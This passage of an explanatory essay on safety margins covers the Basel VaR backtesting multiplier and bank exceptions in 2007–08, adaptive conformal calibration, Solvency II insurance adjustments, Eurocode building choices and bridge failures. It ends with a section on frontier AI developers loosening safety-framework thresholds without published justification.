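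In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes the multiplier should rise, and the bank has to show that its model is sound to avoid the increase. In the red zone, the increase is nearly automatic. The committee allowed one excuse, a sudden change in the whole market that causes many exceptions at once, but only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

A poor model can still pass. The next table gives the chance of landing in each zone, assuming exceptions on different days are independent.

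| Share of days the VaR really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still lands in the green zone in 44% of years. A stricter test would catch more inaccurate models but also penalize more accurate ones. If the yellow zone began at four exceptions, the 98% model would still pass 26% of the time, and an accurate model would fail 24% of the time. The committee therefore used graded zones instead of a single pass mark.

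### Where the factor of 3 came from

Many banks thought a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Basle Committee replied that prices have fatter tails than models usually assume, that volatility can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events.

Hendricks and Hirtle, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, add that even a perfect VaR would be too small a cushion. A bank holding only that much capital could expect to lose more than it held in one ten-day period about every four years, and many banks might do so at the same time. Regulators could have asked for a VaR at 99.999%, but nobody has enough data to check such a figure, so it would have brought "a false sense of precision". Hendricks and Hirtle report that comparisons with banks' trading results, along with the banks' own stress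 tests, supported multiplying VaR by 3. Rowe, writing on Risk.net, calls the multiplier a "regulatory comfort factor" on which national supervisors had apparently agreed.

Mathematicians later found a possible justification. For a normal distribution, the 99% point is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, work out how far it could be for any distribution with a single peak:

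√( 4 / (9 × 0.01) − 1 ) = 6.59 standard deviations

For distributions with a single peak, the worst-case value is 2.83 times the value for a normal distribution, so a multiplier of 3 would cover all of them. Without the single-peak assumption, the ratio is 4.28. Mercadier and Strobel suggest that regulators who accept the assumption could use multipliers between 2 and 3. For the yearly load at the insurers' 99.5% level, the single-peak formula raises the capacity from 151.5 to about 287.

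The calculation allows for error in the assumed shape of the distribution but not in its standard deviation. If volatility doubles, so does the limit. Mercadier and Strobel checked the limit against the share prices of 1,748 firms and never found the actual 1% point beyond it. But they calculated both from the same days, so the check could not reveal a later change in volatility. The committee wanted its factor to cover such changes too, which is a reason not to lower the factor based on this formula.

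### The banks in 2007 and 2008

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) examined daily records from five large American banks. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions. Their VaRs were roughly twice as large as their trading results justified, partly because those results included fees and other income that the VaR left out. Once the financial crisis began, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%, so the five banks' rates ranged from about 7 to 25 exceptions a year.

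*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that UBS, a Swiss bank, had 29 exceptions in 2007. *The risk of value-at-risk* (Campbell) reports that exceptions at major banks rose sharply again in 2008. A VaR with 29 exceptions in 250 days covers only about 88% of days. By the committee's reasoning for normally distributed results, UBS would have needed a multiplier of about 5.8 to get back to 99%, but the rule capped it at 4.

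The models were slow to respond because they gave a lot of weight to old data. The five American banks used between one and five years of market history, and their VaRs took months to catch up with the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested GARCH, a simple type of model that responds faster to recent swings. It still had too many exceptions during the crisis, but fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions no longer came in clusters. Tran and Tran similarly found in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* that GARCH models easily outperformed the internal estimates of seven large international banks. Those banks overstated their VaRs before and after the crisis.

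In 2009, the Basel Committee added a second component to the capital rule, a "stressed" VaR calculated using data from a year of severe market stress and multiplied by at least 3. Suppose a bank has an ordinary VaR of $100 million and a stressed VaR of $250 million. With both multipliers at 3, it must hold $300 million plus $750 million, or $1,050 million. If a crisis raises the ordinary VaR to $250 million, the total rises by 43% to $1,500 million. Under the 1996 formula, the requirement would have risen by 150%, from $300 million to $750 million. The stressed part works like a fixed margin because calm markets don't reduce it, while the ordinary part continues to adjust.

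Basel III later replaced VaR with expected shortfall, and the Bank for International Settlements now lists the Basle Committee's 1996 backtesting rule as superseded.

### Adaptive conformal updating

Machine learning has a similar rule that adjusts after every outcome instead of once a quarter. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this adaptive version of conformal calibration for conditions that change. It replaces the fixed error probability δ with a working level a, which moves after each step t:

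a_{t+1} = a_t + η × (δ − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the outcome exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. A miss lowers a, which widens the next margin. A step without a miss slightly raises a, which narrows it.

Suppose the target miss rate δ is 1%, the step size η is 0.005, and the adjustable miss rate *a* starts at 1%. Each day without a miss raises *a* by 0.00005 and each miss lowers it by 0.00495, so one miss cancels out 99 days without one. After one miss, the next margin has to cover about 99.5% of cases, and after two in a row it has to cover 99.99%. A third consecutive miss takes *a* below zero, which makes the margin infinite for at least the next 97 days. With only 250 past errors to rank, the margin becomes infinite after the second miss, because 250 errors are too few to set a finite margin when *a* is below about 0.4%.

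The long-run guarantee comes from adding up all the updates over T steps:

a_{T+1} − a_1 = η × (δT − number of misses)

Since no outcome can exceed an infinite margin, a can't fall below −η. Rearranging gives

number of misses ≤ δT + (a_1 + η) / η

In the example, this is δT + 3, so there can be at most five misses in 250 days, whatever happens in the market. A similar limit applies to how rare misses can become, so their average rate approaches δ as T grows. Guo notes that adaptive guarantees of this kind, unlike the ordinary conformal one, concern the average over a long run. The chance of a miss on any particular day may be far from δ.

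The rule limits misses to five, compared with 29 at UBS, partly by requiring an infinite margin. A bank cannot hold infinite capital, so it would have to close its positions, and a driverless taxi company would have to stop its service.

A long quiet period also weakens the protection. After 1,000 days without a miss, a would have risen from 1% to 6%, and the limit for the next 250 days would be 15 misses instead of five. The Basel multiplier avoids this problem because it never falls below 3, although the VaR it multiplies can shrink in calm markets.

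A larger step size η makes the margin respond faster but also swing more. Lowering η to 0.0005 would make the margin much steadier, but would raise the limit from δT + 3 to δT + 21. Even a well-chosen controller needs time to recover from an abrupt change. In Guo's simulation, recovery took 123 steps.

### Waiting for a loss

Both rules respond only after a loss has exceeded the margin. This is reasonable for a bank's daily losses, because the bank expects two or three such exceptions a year and can usually survive each one. A few extra exceptions do little damage and signal that the model needs attention.

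The owner of a flood defence designed for a 1-in-200-year flood gets very little evidence of whether its margin is wide enough. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 20 a year, ten times what the designers intended, the owner will still wait an average of 20 years for the first failure. By then people may have drowned, and widening the margin afterwards won't help them. Under the adaptive guarantee, every miss also counts the same, whether the water is an inch too high or ten feet. The Basle Committee only partly addressed this by telling supervisors to worry more about losses far beyond the VaR.

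Developers can get earlier warnings by applying these rules to smaller errors. A driverless-car company could compare the predicted and actual depth of every puddle its cars cross, and widen its safety margin when the predictions get worse. It would then have thousands of observations before any car was in danger. The Basel test similarly uses one-day losses to assess a model that also has to predict ten-day losses.

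Adjusting a margin as evidence arrives works only if small errors and disasters have the same causes. Jorion describes how UBS modelled top-rated mortgage securities as if they were top-rated company bonds. While house prices were rising, those securities hardly moved, so UBS's model gave no sign of the danger. The bank lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article on Risk.net, concludes from the crisis that exceptions, meaning losses larger than a model's limit, can't predict which banks will fail or get into trouble.

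### Margins that rise in a crisis

Suppose a bank's average VaR doubles from $100 million to $200 million in a crisis, and its exceptions push the multiplier from 3 to 4. Under the 1996 formula, its required capital rises from $300 million to $800 million. Investors are unlikely to offer the extra $500 million cheaply, so the bank may sell some positions to reduce the requirement. If many banks do this at once, prices fall further and their VaRs rise again. Forced sales had a similar effect on British pension funds in the gilt crisis of 2022.

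Economists disagree about how strong this effect is for VaR. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that they doubt the increases could have caused strong feedback. They also cite work by Adrian and Shin, who found that large institutions' VaRs lag market volatility and argued that this still makes banks' risk-taking rise and fall with the economy. A faster model would have been more accurate in 2007, but it would probably have forced banks to raise capital or sell assets sooner and more abruptly.

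To give insurers less reason to sell shares after prices fall, Solvency II lets its 39% stress for shares drop by up to ten percentage points. Suppose the shares an insurer holds fall in value from €100 million to €70 million. The charge on them would be €27.3 million at 39%, but €20.3 million at 29%. The disadvantage is that policyholders have a thinner margin just after a crash, which is a problem if prices keep falling.

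A reform of Solvency II, due to apply from 2027, also changes how insurers account for bonds. When investors are nervous, they demand a larger spread (extra interest over a safe investment), and bond prices fall. An insurer that can hold its bonds until they mature may still receive every payment. Solvency II's volatility adjustment therefore reduces the stated value of the insurer's liabilities to offset part of the fall. Before applying the adjustment, the insurer subtracts a "risk correction" for losses it might actually suffer, such as defaults.

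The reform was controversial because the new risk correction rises with spreads, which reduces the help insurers get in a crisis. Legislators responded by capping the correction based on the long-term average spread, but left the size of the cap to later rules. In July 2024 Insurance Europe, the industry's lobby group, argued for a cap of 60% of that average for company bonds, and complained that the European Commission's initial ideas could have allowed a correction of up to 195%. If the average spread is 1 percentage point and the current spread rises to 4 in a crisis, then before other reductions the industry's cap would leave at least 3.4 points to offset the fall in bond prices, while a correction of 195% would leave 2.05.

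The lobby group has a financial interest in a low cap, but its point that defaults vary much less than spreads is sensible. It bases its estimate of the worst losses on 2009, which it considers the most severe crisis of recent decades. It dismisses an American study covering 1866 to 2008 as unsuitable, partly because the study includes riskier bonds than insurers usually hold. In that study, defaults in 1873–1875 reached 36% of the corporate bond market's total face value. A stable cap still depends on judging which past crises are relevant.

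### Pressure to lower a margin

Better knowledge can justify a smaller margin, but a margin can also shrink because someone gave in to pressure, and it is often hard to tell which happened.

#### Insurers' own models

In *Discretionary Decisions in Capital Requirements under Solvency II*, Grochola and Schlütter (2023) studied the choices that 49 listed European insurers made between 2016 and 2020. Optional measures, including the volatility adjustment, raised the insurers' reported solvency ratios (own funds divided by required capital) by an average of 29 percentage points. The volatility adjustment raised the ratio most at insurers that would otherwise have been less solvent and at those most sensitive to interest rates. Grochola and Schlütter conclude that insurers use the measures strategically to improve their reported ratios and mask their market risks.

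The pattern would probably look similar even if every insurer used the measures exactly as intended. The EU created them for companies that hold bonds to match long-term promises, and such companies tend to be sensitive to interest rates anyway.

The evidence on internal models is even less clear. In 2020, 19 of the 49 insurers calculated their market risk with their own models, and these insurers tended to be larger and more solvent. Grochola and Schlütter describe the effect of using an internal model on the solvency ratio as ambiguous. An internal model can remove safety buffers built into the standard formula, but it can also include risks that the formula leaves out, and it usually measures risk more accurately.

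Even accurate models can reduce the total margin if insurers choose which risks to model. Suppose two risks require capital of 30 and 50, and the standard formula charges 40 for each. If the charges are simply added, an insurer that models only the smaller risk will hold 30 + 40 = 70, although it needs 80. Grochola and Schlütter suspect that something like this selection occurs, because insurers with less interest-rate risk were more likely to model that risk themselves. To prevent this, supervisors need to examine the risks left to the formula as well as the accuracy of each model.

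#### National building rules

The Eurocodes recommend values for loads and safety factors but let each country choose some of its own. Markova, Sousa and colleagues, in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, calculated the reliability of beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls under the choices of 20 European countries. For the most common uses of buildings, reliability matched the recommended levels. Some choices led to reliability below the target, notably for certain timber, steel and composite members in places where many people gather, such as theatres, cinemas and concert halls.

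This doesn't show that governments weakened the rules to save money. The Eurocodes themselves are partly responsible, since a country that chose the lowest recommended loads would often miss the target. Local records may also justify a lower load. Markova and colleagues compared countries' choices at about the same time, so their results can't show whether any country's margin was shrinking.

#### Longer and lighter bridges

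Sibly and Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, examined how margins can shrink over decades. They studied the failures of the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge (1940). In their account, engineers started with a cautious version of a new design. As it succeeded, they made later versions longer or lighter, until an effect that had been too small to matter in the early bridges became the main danger.

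The design calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge left out the deck's oscillation in the wind. The main span was 2,800 feet long, but the girders that stiffened it were only 8 feet deep. A better theory of suspension bridges had shown that the cables themselves provided much of the stiffness needed to carry traffic and steady wind. The theory justified lighter decks with a smaller margin against those loads, but the heavy decks of older bridges had also protected them against oscillation.

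Four famous failures can't show how often this happens, because many engineers extended existing designs successfully. But they do suggest that before reducing a margin, an engineer should ask what else the spare strength or weight was doing, including anything nobody designed it to do.

#### Frontier AI thresholds

Developers of frontier AI models revise their safety frameworks much more often than engineers revise building codes. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to weaken between versions without a clear justification. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If each company can relax its standards because another has done so, the industry's margin can shrink without any new evidence that the models are safe.

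Some revisions are probably improvements. Companies wrote their early thresholds before they had much experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. It would be unwise to hold a developer to a bad test just because it has already published it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a threshold or weakened its commitment. An explicit limit on acceptable risk would help, because a company could then replace a poor test while outsiders checked that the limit hadn't changed.

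Developers could also adopt the Basel rule's burden of proof. A company would keep its old threshold until it had published evidence for a new one. Ideally, it would publish that evidence before it knew whether its next model would cross the old threshold. The company could still lower its margin when it learned something new, but it would be harder to do so just because a model was ready to sell.
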